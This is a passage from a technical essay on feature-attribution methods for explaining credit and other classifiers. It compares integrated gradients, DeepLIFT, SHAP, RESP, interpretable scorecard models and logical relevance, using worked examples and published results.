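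Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a *baseline* x′, a neutral input such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1. The scores of all the features always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and check that the scores add up to about this difference.

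The toy classifier has no useful gradient, but a lender could replace it with the smooth score F = x1·(x2 + x3 − x2·x3), which gives the same result for all eight yes-or-no records. At (1,1,1) the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 and x3. This is the same pattern as COUNTER, again because changing x2 or x3 alone has no effect. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0,0,0) gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/6 each to x2 and x3.

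These scores depend on more than the eight records. If the lender squares x1 in the formula, the results for all eight records stay the same, but the scores become 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The scores change because the path runs through inputs such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the two formulas differ. An auditor can therefore use queries to reproduce integrated gradients only if the model accepts such in-between inputs and returns a number for them.

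Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to have *implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. Gradients and integrated gradients have this property, but it does not determine a single correct score. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to x1, while a Shapley-style average splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. They also argued that only their method satisfies certain axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later researchers found counterexamples, and offers corrected versions of the claim.

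Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods which are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. Linear here means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. In a model with one feature, for example, completeness forces the feature's score to equal F(x) − F(x′) whether the output is rising or falling at x, so the user cannot tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once a user has defined the task precisely, evaluating the model many times can work better. A developer who has the gradients may therefore still do better with queries when the question is about the model's behaviour.

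Integrated gradients, whose scores depend only on a network's outputs, has helped researchers find a fault inside a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. The scores led the researchers to suspect a fault, but they had to examine the architecture to find the cause, which was that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

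### How close queries can come to a gradient

When a model returns numerical outputs, an outsider can estimate its gradients by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* extends this idea to integrated gradients with a method called GEEX. It queries the model at many random points around an input and weights each output by the direction of its point from the input. The average approximates the gradient, and repeating the procedure along the path from a baseline approximates integrated gradients. With enough samples, the scores satisfy completeness. In tests on images, GEEX performed competitively with methods that had full access. In such cases, white-box access makes gradients more exact and requires less computation, but it does not add a new kind of information.

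Labels are much less useful, because small changes seldom flip them. Baehrens and colleagues get around this by fitting a smooth probability model to the labels that the classifier gives to many records, then taking the gradient of this imitation. They tried this on 150 iris flowers with a classifier that returned only labels, and the imitation disagreed with it on 3% of the flowers. According to the gradients, one species differed from *Iris versicolor* in having smaller petals and another in having larger ones. These explanations are sensible, but strictly speaking they explain the imitation rather than the original classifier.

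*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes DFAX, a method that needs only a dataset and the labels the classifier has already assigned to it, with no further queries. An auditor with thousands of labelled records could use it, but it is of little use to an applicant who has only the label for their own record.

### Methods that depend on how the network is built

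Another family of methods does depend on the implementation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass credit for the network's output back through the layers, one at a time, to the input features. DeepLIFT works with differences from a baseline. If a unit's input is 2 above its baseline value and its output is 1 above, the unit passes back half a point of credit for each point its input gained.

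Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both return 0 whenever x1 is below 1, and above that they perform the same subtraction. For the input x1 = 3, x2 = 1, both return 1. With a baseline of (0,0), DeepLIFT divides up the credit as follows:

- In f, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, but the output gains only 1. Each contribution therefore counts half. The feature x1 contributed 3 and gets 1.5, and x2 contributed −1 and gets −0.5.
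- In g, the inner unit has already subtracted 1 from x1, so x1 contributes 2. The quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, as does the output, so contributions count in full. The feature x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1.

Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives different scores for f and g.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect, because training may arrive at either network by chance and the difference means nothing to a user. A supporter of white-box explanation could answer that f and g calculate differently and that an explanation should reflect that. But the only difference here is which feature the constant 1 counts against. DeepLIFT's scores change with that detail but don't reveal it, since nobody could work out from "2 and −1" that the network subtracts 1 early.

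Some layer-by-layer methods misrepresent the function. In f, raising x2 lowers the output whenever the output is positive. But two older techniques, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, always give x2 a score of zero because they discard negative signals on the way back through a ReLU.

### An explanation designed together with the model

Developers can avoid these problems by building a model whose parts already mean something. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, did so for the competition in which FICO released its credit data. Theirs is the white-box explanation that Bertossi and colleagues compared with RESP. It works in five steps:

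1. The model turns each of the 23 features into yes-or-no conditions, such as "the external risk estimate is below 64". Each condition that holds adds points. For features that should only ever raise or only ever lower the risk, the developers restrict the signs of the points so that the model obeys.
2. It sorts the features into 10 groups called *subscales*, each with one to four related features. The delinquency subscale, for example, covers late payments.
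3. In the first layer, a logistic regression for each subscale adds up the points and converts the total into a probability of default.
4. In the second layer, another logistic regression multiplies the 10 probabilities by weights, adds them up and converts the result into a final probability.
5. To explain a prediction, the method picks the two subscales with the largest weighted probabilities, then the two conditions in each that contributed the most points.

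*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a fuller account of the model, notes that it has the form of a small neural network. Unlike most neural networks, it has intermediate values that a loan officer can read as risk estimates. In the original model, an external risk estimate of 63 or less adds 1.799 points, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.

For one sample applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, the delinquency subscale contributed 1.973 and the account-age subscale contributed 1.947. The explanation listed two conditions about late payments, followed by "average months in file is 48 or less" and "average months in file is 69 or less". The last two concern the same feature, which can happen because the conditions overlap.

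### The FICO comparison in full

Bertossi and colleagues started with 10,459 credit records, removed 588 in which every value was missing, and set aside 1,975 for testing. Their version of the model used non-overlapping ranges, so no feature could appear twice in an explanation. These ranges turned the 23 features into 165 yes-or-no inputs. The model labelled 1,020 people as high risk, and 101 of them got no RESP explanation.

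To measure agreement, they took the top four features from each method and calculated the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of four that share two features score 2/6, or 0.33.

| Lists compared | Average Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| FICO explanation and RESP | 0.276 |
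| FICO explanation and SHAP | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |
| SHAP and KernelSHAP | 0.44 |

Bertossi and colleagues describe RESP as very close to the white-box explanation, which seems too strong for a coefficient of 0.276. The two explanations shared at least one feature for 86.8% of the people, and most of the others had no RESP explanation. SHAP and the FICO explanation shared at least one feature for 88.5%. RESP agreed with the white-box method about as well as with SHAP.

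The last row of the table compares exact SHAP with KernelSHAP, a common approximation that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per person on average, and the exact calculation took 19.8 seconds. But for 58% of the people, the two methods' top four features had at most two in common. Both nominally calculate the same score, so some of the disagreement between methods in practice may come from approximation rather than differences in principle.

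### The applicant whose risk estimate flips the decision

The refused applicant with an external risk estimate of 61 is the clearest example of what the FICO explanation can miss. The method ranked her subscales by their contributions to her overall risk of 0.61. Delinquency came first with 1.74, and the external risk estimate, a subscale of its own, came second with 1.29. The explanation therefore began with two delinquency features, the worst delinquency in the past 12 months and the percentage of accounts never delinquent. Her external risk estimate came third, although it had more points than any other feature in her record.

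Raising the estimate to 81 flips her label, which no change to either delinquency feature does alone. The weights that Bertossi and colleagues published are detailed enough to follow the change through the model:

| Step | Estimate of 61 | Estimate of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Total points in the subscale | 1.56 | −1.43 |
| Subscale risk | 0.826 | 0.193 |
| Contribution to the final total (risk × 1.566) | 1.29 | 0.30 |
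| Final total | 0.47 | −0.52 |
| Final risk | 0.61 | 0.37 |

An estimate of 61 is worth 2.99 points and an estimate of 81 is worth none, which is enough to bring the final risk below the threshold of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a delinquency feature would have to lose about 0.77 points to flip the label. Bertossi and colleagues report that the weights for both delinquency features lie between 1.5 and 1.9, so switching to another value can save at most 0.4 points. (That range is hard to reconcile with the 1.00 and 0.57 points they list for her current values, but they could establish that neither feature flips the label simply by running the model.)

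Anyone with the weights can fill in this table without querying the model. The FICO method uses the same weights, but to find which parts of the model added most to her total.

### How much the comparison can support

The researchers tested a reconstruction of Chen and colleagues' method, since the 2018 paper lacked some details and the online demonstration did not seem to match the paper. Their results therefore apply to a close variant of the original method.

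RESP and SHAP also used different reference distributions. Bertossi and colleagues drew each feature's value independently for RESP but used the test records for SHAP. They could not use the same distribution for both, because the exact SHAP calculation was intractable with independent features and RESP gave meaningless results on the test records. This difference probably explains one of the largest disagreements. The time since the last credit inquiry was the most frequent top feature under the other two methods but never came first under SHAP. The researchers attribute its low SHAP score to the test records. For each value of the feature, about as many people were high risk as low risk, so revealing it first hardly changed the expected label. Revealing it late changed nothing either, because by then almost no other record matched the person on all the features already revealed. They conclude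 the result is an artefact of the distribution, so it is poor evidence about SHAP in general.

Nobody knows the correct explanation for any of the 1,020 people. Bertossi and colleagues want individual explanations, so they count the greater variation in RESP's top features from person to person in its favour. That variation is a strength only if the reasons really differ between people. Bertossi and colleagues also judge the FICO explanation by RESP's own standard, which is whether a feature can flip the label.

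Ju and colleagues warn against tests like this, which use one attribution method as the standard for judging another. They compared three methods for scoring the words in film reviews by changing the high-scoring words and measuring the effect on the prediction. One method did best when they deleted the words, another when they replaced them, and the third when they blanked out the unimportant words instead. Each time, the method that did best was the one most similar to the test.

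### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin, who also helped design the 2018 credit model, thinks developers should stop trying to explain black boxes when the stakes are high. They should instead start with a model that people can follow, which serves as its own explanation.

She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. This objection applies to imitations, such as the smooth model fitted to the iris labels, but not to exact RESP or SHAP scores. Such a score correctly states only one fact about the classifier and does not try to replace it.

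Rudin's second objection does apply to behavioural scores. Even a model that imitates another's predictions almost perfectly may use different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. She would call such findings "summaries of predictions" and reserve the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes. By that usage, RESP and SHAP scores are also summaries of predictions.

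Rudin also criticizes some methods that look inside the model. Saliency maps, many of which are computed from gradients, highlight the parts of an image that are important to a neural network's output. She shows two nearly identical maps for one picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps indicate which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

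Rudin's argument depends partly on interpretable models predicting well, and she thinks they usually do for records with meaningful features, such as credit files. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. Chen and colleagues found that their credit model was as accurate as the other machine-learning methods they tried, on average over five random splits of the data.

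She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule. A lender with data like FICO's could not provide that proof.

However, the rule would not make every explanation simple. The applicant with a risk estimate of 61 faced an interpretable model, but the short list drawn from it still left out the change that would have helped her most. Chen and colleagues criticise explanations of black boxes for giving reasons that are true but incomplete, and such a list can have the same fault. Rudin's proposal protects her by giving her access to the whole model, where she or an adviser can look up the effect of an estimate of 81.

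### What each choice costs

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested both approaches. They trained four types of black-box model on 13 public datasets and explained them with several methods, including SHAP. They then turned each explanation back into a predictor. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's scores at each of its values to get one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they read off its value on each curve and added the results. If the explanation describes how the model uses its features, this sum should come close to the model's output.

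For the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they report accuracy as the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black-box models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The additive model, the interpretable option here, also has one curve per feature, and anyone can read its predictions off the curves. Choosing it over the black box lowers accuracy by 0.017, which means fewer than two additional wrongly ranked pairs in every hundred. The black box with SHAP keeps the full accuracy, but the user understands less of the model that makes the decision. Across all 13 datasets, the predictor rebuilt from the explanation accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black box's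 output. When the researchers shuffled the values on each curve, it did worse than always predicting the average, so the 80% depends on what the explanation contains.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results count somewhat against Rudin's position, since the black box is more accurate and its explanation conveys nearly as much about the outcome as the interpretable model does. They add that the debate also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their numbers do not measure. But the same numbers can support Rudin. The additive model's AUC of 0.900 is arguably "similar" to the black box's 0.917, and its users see the whole model, while SHAP users miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's behavior.

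Separate curves leave out, among other things, how features work together. In the toy model with fair-coin features, the best possible set of curves accounts for 11/15 of the variation in the label, or 73%. The rest comes from interactions between features, such as a missed payment mattering only when debts are high. A black box can refuse an applicant because of a combination that never appears in her explanation. A fitted additive model would miss these combinations too, but it would not use them to refuse anyone.

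The study is also less informative about lending than about other fields. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns take only two values, which makes it hard to tell explanation methods apart. The remaining 13 datasets include wine ratings, spam emails and several medical conditions, but no loans. The test on FICO's records, in which the interpretable model lost no accuracy, is still more relevant to a bank.

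## What it means for a feature to be relevant

Two auditors with the same access to the toy classifier can disagree about whether the short credit history mattered in the decision on applicant (1,1,1). One changes only the history, sees that the classifier still refuses her, and concludes that it did not matter. The other computes SHAP scores, finds that the history has a contribution of 1/12, and concludes that it did. Both are right, because they mean different things by "matter". Much of the argument between supporters of queries and supporters of internals is also about what "matter" means.

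### Four meanings

Researchers call a feature relevant in at least four senses:

- Changing the feature flips this decision, either alone or after a contingency. COUNTER and RESP measure this.
- The feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set. A set of features is *sufficient* if the applicant's values for those features guarantee her label whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Logicians call such a set an *abductive explanation* and its members *logically relevant*.
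- Learning the feature's value moves the expected output. SHAP measures this.
- The program uses the feature in its computation.

For the applicant (1,1,1), high debts and a missed payment guarantee a refusal whatever her credit history, so {x1, x2} is sufficient. So is {x1, x3}. High debts alone are not enough, since (1,0,0) gets the loan. The missed payment and short history together are not enough either, since (0,1,1) also gets it. All three features are therefore logically relevant.

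| Meaning | x1: high debts | x2: missed payment | x3: short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the label alone | yes | no | no |
| Flips it after a contingency | yes | yes | yes |
| In a minimal sufficient set | yes | yes | yes |
| Moves the expected output (SHAP) | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Queries can settle only the first three meanings. The fourth has no row because the answer depends on the program. For this applicant, Program B uses x3 and Program A does not.

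In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) built a language that keeps these notions separate, so a user can query a model for its relevant features, its minimal sufficient sets or the smallest change that flips a label. They argue that no single concept of explanation is best for every user, model or application.

### Where the meanings come apart

Another applicant, (1,1,0), has high debts and a missed payment but a long credit history. The classifier refuses her too. Her only minimal sufficient set is {x1, x2}, so her credit history is logically irrelevant.

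x3 is also irrelevant under RESP. Changing x3 alone has no effect, and no contingency is available because changing x1 or x2 already gets her the loan. RESP and logical relevance agree because a set of features is sufficient only if it includes at least one feature from every set whose change could flip the label. The features in the minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the features in the minimal sets that flip the label. Bertossi defines his version of x-Resp through those flipping sets, so it is zero exactly when a feature is logically irrelevant.

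SHAP gives a different result, with scores of −1/12 for her long history, 5/12 for her high debts and 7/24 for her missed payment. The score for the long history is the average change in the expected label when we reveal it, taken over the six orders of revealing the features. With fair-coin features, revealing it first lowers the expected label from 3/8 to 1/4, which happens in two of the orders. Revealing it second, after the high debts, lowers the expected label from 3/4 to 1/2. In the other three orders it changes nothing.

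SHAP thus assigns weight to a feature that could not have changed her result. The −1/12 is arguably sensible, because a long history usually helps applicants and hers counted in her favour until the other two facts determined the result. But it could also mislead her into thinking that her history had some bearing on the refusal.

### The criticism of SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva hold that it is misleading. They first made the case in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and have since extended it in a series of papers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two yes-or-no features and a numerical output:

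- If x1 = 1, the output is 1.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output is 3/2.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the output is −1/2.

The record to explain is (1,1), with output 1. Since x1 = 1 guarantees that output, {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set, and x2 is irrelevant. If all four records are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

| Features held at 1 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 |
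| x2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Revealing x1 first adds 1/4 and revealing it after x2 subtracts 1/4, so its SHAP score, the average of the two, is 0. Revealing x2 first adds 1/2 and revealing it second adds nothing, so its score is 1/4. Only x2 gets a nonzero score, even though x1 alone fixes the output and changing x2 cannot affect it while x1 stays at 1.

The wrong ranking does not depend on the exact cancellation that produces the zero. If we replace −1/2 with 0 in the model, x1 gets −1/16 and x2 gets 3/16, so x2 still ranks above x1.

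Irrelevant features can also rank highest in ordinary yes-or-no classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a classifier with four features that returns 1 only when x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. For the record (0,0,0,0), which gets the label 0, the minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3, x4}. Yet the irrelevant x1 scores 0.1719, while x2, x3 and x4 each score −0.1198. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe further cases in models with continuous outputs, so sudden jumps in the output can't be the cause.

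### How often it happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables. They report the share of functions that show each problem for at least one record. Since every function has 16 records, their counts also give the share of records affected, which is much lower for most of the problems:

| Problem | Functions | Records |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
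| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

"Larger" means larger in absolute value. Small non-zero scores for irrelevant features are almost universal, but the worst case is rare. Most of these functions are also nothing like a classifier that anyone would train.

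In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore examined two decision trees from earlier publications. An irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 151 of 768 records (19.7%) for a medical tree, and in 82 of 486 (16.8%) for a tree that judges whether a melon is ripe. In five further models built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the records they tested. These figures assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is not true of real patients or melons.

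The medical tree diagnoses meningococcal disease in one patient who is over five, lives in a rural area, and has no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and area together guarantee that result, as do age and the absence of vomiting, so petechiae are irrelevant. But the absence of petechiae has a SHAP score of −0.1428, about three times the magnitude of the scores for area and the absence of vomiting, which are each 0.0449.

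### What a defender of SHAP can say

For another patient, the same tree diagnoses the disease from petechiae alone, so their absence lowers the expected output. The score of −0.1428 therefore means that the absence of petechiae usually counts against the diagnosis, not that this diagnosis depended on it.

The first reading fits SHAP scores, which divide the difference between the prediction and the average output among the features, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) restates. This definition does not guarantee a score of zero for a feature that is irrelevant to a particular record. SHAP gives zero to a feature that never affects the output for any record, but x2 in the two-feature example affects the output whenever x1 is 0.

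Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. They reply that an irrelevant feature plays no part in keeping the prediction or in any minimal change that alters it, so a measure of importance should give it a score of zero. This is convincing if the user wants to know what kept the prediction the same or what would change it. It doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about how much each feature contributes to the prediction's distance from the average. But many users want to know what would change a decision, and they see only a ranked list labelled "importance".

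Létoffé and colleagues also quote a weaker defence of SHAP, that it is used in leading journals and that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. The counterexamples justify checking such conclusions when they depend on which features could change a prediction, but give little reason to doubt a study that used SHAP only to describe departures from an average.

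### Corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) puts the flaws down solely to the choice of v, the function that gives each set of features its worth. The averaging over orders can stay. Létoffé and colleagues describe the replacement, which the same group presented in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025):

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

A feature now earns credit only in the orders in which its arrival makes the set sufficient. In the two-feature example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For the two toy applicants the scores are:

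| Feature | (1,1,1): SHAP | (1,1,1): corrected | (1,1,0): SHAP | (1,1,0): corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1: debts | 11/24 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| x2: missed payment | 1/12 | 1/6 | 7/24 | 1/2 |
| x3: credit history | 1/12 | 1/6 | −1/12 | 0 |

A feature's corrected score is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Corrected scores also don't depend on the numbers a developer assigns to the classes, whereas renumbering three classes from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 7 can change every SHAP score.

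The proposal doesn't require access to the model's internals, although it comes from researchers who favour logical analysis. Létoffé and colleagues describe one version that tests sufficiency using the model's logical structure and another that uses a sample of inputs and outputs. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) adds that two trees with identical predictions have identical corrected scores. Programs A and B would therefore get the same corrected scores, which, like SHAP scores, don't show which data a program used.

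Unlike SHAP, they can also give a trivial feature a top score because of a single unusual input, since sufficiency ignores how likely an input is. In the earlier example, the bank would have accepted Alice if she had been born in Luxembourg but refused her for nearly any other birthplace. Since changing her birthplace alone can flip the label, no set of features is sufficient without it. Birthplace therefore belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and no other feature has a higher corrected score, although its COUNTER score is close to zero.

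Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, partly fix this by counting counterfactuals. In their example, changing any two of features 1, 2 and 3 can flip a record's label, but changing any single feature cannot. There is one counterfactual for features 1 and 2, four for 1 and 3, and two for 2 and 3. The corrected scores are 1/3 each, because any two features are sufficient. The new score based on Shapley values splits each pair's count equally between its two features, then divides by the number of pairs. Feature 3 gets 1, feature 1 gets 5/6 and feature 2 gets 1/2. Irrelevant features still get zero, and a feature with one unusual counterfactual no longer gets as much credit as a feature with hundreds. But every counterfactual counts equally, however unrealistic it is.

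Létoffé and colleagues tested whether the correction makes a practical difference. They computed SHAP scores and approximate corrected scores for classifiers trained on 11 datasets, using the same sampled inputs for both. They then compared the top five features using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the highest-ranked features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0.00 for handwritten digits, and was below 0.5 for eight of the datasets. They report essentially no correlation, which is too strong a claim for the iris flowers but fair for most of the other datasets. The test shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but not which ranking would serve a user better.

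None of these scores measures whether a feature is associated with the real outcome, such as whether borrowers default. Suppose recorded income includes a one-off bonus that has no bearing on repayment, and a second feature records the bonus. A good model subtracts the bonus from income, so it uses the bonus feature even though that feature has no association with default. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features *suppressor variables* and lists methods that assign importance to them. These include SHAP and counterfactuals, which need only queries, and gradients and integrated gradients, which developers usually compute from the model's internals.

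### An impossibility theorem

A user may also want to know something more local, such as whether the score would go up if her income rose a little. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on this kind of question. To state the theorem exactly, let f be a model with p features, x a record, X a draw from a reference distribution (which they call the baseline), and Φ_j the score the method gives feature j.

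- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the gap between this output and the average one, so Φ_1 + … + Φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p), then Φ_j is the score that x_j would get in the one-feature model f_j.

SHAP always has both properties, but integrated gradients is complete only if the model is smooth enough.

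The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near x, for instance that the output rises with feature j or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues judge her by the worst case. *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that she correctly keeps it. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that she correctly rejects the first. The theorem states that, whatever rule she uses,

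specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but have the same scores:

1. Choose any behaviour for feature j near x, such as a rising line. Outside that neighbourhood, continue the function with straight lines.
2. With one feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. The behaviour near x fixes f(x), but tilting an outer line changes the average E[f(X)]. The right tilt gives any score we like, including zero.
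3. Do the same for a falling line, again with a score of zero. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the others can contribute nothing.
4. The user sees zeros for both models, so she rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability r in both cases. Her specificity is at most 1 − r and her sensitivity at most r, which gives the inequality.

This relies on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around x, and the baseline must put some probability outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, since otherwise tilting the outer lines would not change the average. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the constructed ones. Neural networks built from ReLU units are rich enough, but linear models are not, and their scores do reveal the direction. The theorem is stated for continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say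 the same proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values, but that still excludes the yes-or-no features of the toy classifier.

### A score with the wrong sign

The problem appears even in a model with one feature, such as f(x) = 0.75x² − x. With a baseline of 0, every complete method attributes −0.25 to the feature at x = 1, because f(1) = −0.25 and f(0) = 0. But the slope, 1.5x − 1, is +0.5 at x = 1. If f is an applicant's credit score and x is her income, her income counts against her in the explanation, although earning slightly more would raise her credit score.

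The score correctly reflects the overall change from x = 0 to x = 1, over which the output falls to a low at x = 2/3 and only partly recovers. But it doesn't indicate how the output would change if x moved slightly from 1. Bilodeau and colleagues study the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, which includes this example, and draw a at random from a standard normal distribution. For baselines on which xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models.

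Scores near zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. By the theorem, such a value is compatible with a large effect.

The theorem applies to a kind of summary, whether it is computed from queries or from the model's internals. It covers integrated gradients, which a developer computes from the internals and which also gives −0.25 in the one-feature example. COUNTER is not complete in general, but it equals SHAP on models that are sums of one-feature functions, so it also fails on the two models in the proof. All these scores compare the record with inputs that may be far from it. The plain gradient does not, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it identifies sensitivity to a small enough change without error. Someone limited to queries can do nearly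 as well by raising x from 1 to 1.01 and observing that the output rises from −0.25 to about −0.245.

### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the networks that people actually train behave so badly. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 test records per network, with two tasks in mind:

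- *Recourse*: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- *Spurious features*: does changing the feature make the output vary unusually strongly, more than in 80% of comparable cases?

To establish the right answers, they made 20 copies of each record, varied the feature by up to 10% of its spread in either direction, and ran the network on every copy. They then checked how well a user could guess those answers from the explanation scores.

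SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The choice of baseline affected how well integrated gradients did, but there was no way to know in advance which baseline was better. Plain gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to describe well.

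These results support the theorem for the two tasks, which both involve small changes to one feature. They do not show whether SHAP correctly describes distance from the average, or whether its ranking of features is useful for some other purpose. The researchers found the right answers by querying the networks directly, so users could do the same for these tasks instead of relying on SHAP.

### Asking the model directly

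Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries and calculate how many the spurious-feature task requires. Suppose the model's output is zero at the original record, and a user wants to know whether it reaches ε when the feature rises by up to δ. The user picks n values at random in that range, queries the model at each, and reports an effect if any output is above zero.

If there is no effect, she never reports one, so her specificity is 1. If there is one, she could still miss it, but not easily when the model is smooth. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature. An output that reaches ε must then stay positive for a distance of ε/L on either side, a stretch of width 2ε/L. Each query lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so

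sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a change of up to 5%, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. If ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per query drops to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. By the formula, 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000 queries; Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000. These figures assume that the effect peaks well inside the range. If it peaks at the edge, part of the stretch lies outside the range and the user needs more queries.

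The guarantee also depends on L. The user cannot establish L from queries alone, because the classifier's output could always have a narrow spike between the inputs she has tried. A developer who reads the network's weights can calculate an upper limit for L.

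## Which hypothetical inputs to ask about

In that last calculation, the user chose the range from which to draw her test values. Anyone who computes a RESP or SHAP score must similarly choose a reference distribution, because both scores compare the applicant's label with a weighted average over altered records. The classifier labels each altered record, and the reference distribution determines its weight.

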